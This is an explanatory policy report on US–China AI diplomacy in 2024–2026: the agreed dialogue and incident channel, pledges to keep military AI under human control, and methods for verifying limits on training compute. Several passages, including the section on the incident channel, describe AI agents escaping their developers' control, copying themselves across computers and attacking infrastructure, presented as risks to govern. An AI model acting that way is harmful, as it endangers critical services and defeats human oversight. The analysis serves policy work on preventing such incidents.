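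After senior officials met in August 2024, China indicated that there would be a second round of intergovernmental dialogue, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. That round did not take place before President Biden left office. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the Geneva channel did not survive the change of administration, mainly because of how it was staffed.

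In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was easy for the United States to accept because it had adopted the same policy in 2022. The statement does not cover the use of AI in the systems that warn a president of an attack. Researchers at Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, consider a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and want the two countries to agree on specific red lines.

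### Trade negotiators take over

Trump and Xi agreed to restart government talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). By then the two countries had gone two years without an official AI dialogue. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls the gap remarkable given how fast AI had developed. In July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in talks with the Americans.

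Trade negotiators now led the talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first such AI dialogue in New York on 20 September, as part of a round of trade talks (Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). One practical reason for the change, according to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, was that the trade teams already met often. The commentary also predicted that they would give more attention to export controls.

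That summer's incidents influenced the agenda. Bessent wanted a shared understanding of the main dangers, including AI agents escaping control and non-state groups carrying out attacks, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026). He blamed OpenAI's management for the break-in at Hugging Face and said AI companies could slow down whenever they liked.

### Two texts for one agreement

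Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs. The two governments then published separate accounts of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
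|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese government's text didn't use the term. This makes little practical difference for now, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI. It could matter if officials draft a joint protocol, because "superintelligence" normally has a much narrower meaning that might not cover an escaped coding agent. The mismatch between the two governments' accounts is also a reason for caution when only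 one of them describes what both have agreed.

The governments disagreed about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Two days after the agreement, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman welcomed the talks but said the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

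AI was one of eight outcomes in the Chinese release. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) adds that the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum could also matter for AI, because an AI incident that looked like an attack would quickly become a military problem.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

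Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Their governments gave three different descriptions of what they had agreed about AI.

| Source | Claim | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | The two countries need some guardrails for AI | Spoken remark, without details |
| Chinese government | The two countries should keep AI "always under human control" | Official account of the meeting |
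| Bessent | Humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | Television interview the next day |

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed global regulation of AI. These positions are compatible, since two countries can agree on guardrails without accepting global rules, but Trump's is hard to interpret because he didn't identify any guardrails. China's wording could fit almost any policy, including its existing ones.

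Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His claim would be the most important of the three if both governments confirmed it, but it rests on that interview, whereas the Lima statement on nuclear weapons appeared in writing.

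The claim is also vague. A human could be "involved" by approving every strike or only by choosing the mission in advance, and a missile defence system may have just seconds to react. Udinmwen (2026) noted on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

### Did the dialogue meet by its deadline?

Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue by the end of November. In October a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman declined to give a date and referred a reporter to the responsible department (Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*). On 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would "advance" the dialogue. Two weeks later, five days after the summit, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still gave November for the next round.

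The deadline was therefore met only if the leaders' conversation counts or officials held a session without publicising it. Missing it would not be very serious in itself, since the governments could meet a few weeks late, but the round promised in August 2024 was also delayed, and then an election ended the channel.

Trump and Xi had at least a full agenda to hand down. According to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, reported that Chinese negotiators had been short of time in September and wanted to settle specifics in November. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reproduces its list of questions:

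- What counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control?
- Which incidents must a government report, how quickly, and with what information?
- What happens if a government fails to report one?

### What an incident channel can do

An incident channel is most useful when one country might mistake an accident for an attack. If AI agents escaped from an American company's test and broke into Chinese hospitals and power companies, Chinese investigators would trace the attack to American servers and might conclude that the US government was responsible. In an early call, US officials could explain that it was an accident, which addresses to block, and when the company expected to shut the agents down. The channel would also help against criminals who used a stolen model to attack both countries.

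However, the caller has to know about the accident first. The American laws written specifically for frontier AI incidents are state laws, which require companies to report to the states and usually allow them several days. Agents that copy themselves from one computer to another could spread widely in a single day, so the federal government might learn of an accident from its victims.

The country receiving the call also can't easily check whether the report is true. A government that had launched a deliberate attack could use the same channel to claim it was an accident. Honest reports reveal what an unreleased model can do and how its developer lost control of it, so both governments would be tempted to report only what the other side was about to discover anyway.

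As of mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a better precedent than their 1963 hotline. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of particular events, such as an accidental or unauthorised explosion of a nuclear weapon. A similar list for AI could start with a model copying itself outside its developer's control or attacking another country's infrastructure.

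Even a perfect channel would not limit the pace of development, because officials would use it after something had gone wrong and both countries could keep racing between calls. If China and the United States are in an assurance game, the channel could contribute to restraint indirectly, since several years of honest reports could make each more confident that the other would keep a larger promise.

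### What a limit on pace would need

SALT I, the first Soviet–American agreement to limit nuclear missiles, had three elements that the AI talks lack. It limited missile launchers, which both sides could count. Each side could check the other's compliance by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. If one side suspected cheating, it could raise the matter in a joint commission and ultimately withdraw from the agreement.

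SALT I limited missile launchers but not warheads, so the United States and the Soviet Union fitted several warheads to each missile and their arsenals kept growing. Similarly, a limit on AI chips or training compute would restrict AI capabilities less as algorithms improved.

More efficient algorithms could quickly defeat inspectors. If the two countries banned training runs above 10^26 operations, a run at the limit would occupy about 32,000 Nvidia H200 chips for three months, assuming each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second. With cooling, the chips would draw roughly 45 megawatts, which is hard to hide. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, two years later a developer could train an equally capable model in the same time with about 900 chips and 1.3 megawatts, which would fit in an ordinary commercial building.

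### How inspectors could check

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to detect forbidden training runs or secret data centres. Some need no cooperation from the suspected country, some need its permission, and others depend on special rules for chips. The paper also describes how a government might evade each method, and the main options have quite different weaknesses.

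| Method | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity use | Large data centres | Can't show what the chips are doing, and may miss small sites |
| A register of chips from the factory onwards | How many chips each country has | Misses smuggled chips and secret production |
| Visits to data centres | Whether a site matches its declaration | The host can refuse, and visitors might learn secrets |
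| Records kept by the chips | Whether they took part in a large training run | Needs secure technology that both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers | Projects hidden from every other method | Depends on people taking great personal risks |

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how the records might work. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. The developer would keep enough information about the training run to prove how it had produced that model. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and compare the snapshots with the developer's account.

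The sample could be small. If a country had a million registered chips and used 10,000 of them for a forbidden training run, checking 300 at random would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one of those 10,000. But they would have no chance of finding a run on unregistered chips, so the method works only if the register is nearly complete. Shavit also left several technical problems unsolved, including how to verify a developer's account of its training.

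Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They describe six largely independent layers of checks, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. A cheater would have to get past all the layers at once. They acknowledge that much of the technology has yet to be built or tested against determined attackers.

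Getting both governments to trust the equipment may be as hard as engineering it. Chinese regulators have questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips, so Beijing is unlikely to accept monitoring features that only American companies understand. Washington would have similar doubts about Huawei's chips. American export controls also make the register harder to complete, because they encourage Chinese companies to smuggle chips, rent them abroad or make their own.

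Inspections would also have to be frequent. The American lead is about four to seven months, so if inspectors came only twice a year, a cheater could advance by nearly that much before anyone noticed. The simplest response to cheating is for the other side to resume development, but that punishes the cheater only if it has not already pulled too far ahead.

### Hopes and doubts

The full headline of the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published ten days before the September summit, ends with "Don't count them out either." ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), a discussion among China specialists, says the meeting launched the AI dialogue but left competition over technology and the status of Taiwan unresolved.

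Optimists think the talks can work even if the two countries don't trust each other. Xiao, of Tsinghua CISS, argues that the two countries should cooperate on practical matters while they compete. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, draw on a forum where American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998, and conclude that such talks can last if they happen regularly, cover a narrow subject and offer something to both sides. The September summit produced no major breakthrough, but analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) said the working groups it set up could stop disputes from escalating.

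The history of that naval forum also supports the sceptics. In August 2022 China cancelled the forum's meetings and suspended climate talks because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. That cut off communication when an accident at sea would have been especially dangerous. A quarrel over tariffs or chips could just as easily halt an AI dialogue attached to trade talks.

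According to an earlier analysis on the website China-US Focus, an AI hotline would probably be of little use, because past crisis channels between the two countries have had problems. In 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, American officials struggled for hours to reach anyone in Beijing. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The analysis also describes a formal AI treaty as unlikely soon, and parallel promises by the two countries as difficult to verify or enforce.

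The sceptics are right to doubt that a limit on the pace of AI development is achievable in the near future, since Trump has rejected one and nobody has shown that inspectors could enforce it. Their case against the incident channel is weaker, because a channel that works only half the time could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding and would require little of either government. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends starting with a few narrowly defined technical risks and leaving red lines and limits on releases until the two sides have built some trust. It also recommends keeping export controls out of these talks, which will be difficult while the same negotiators handle both AI and trade.
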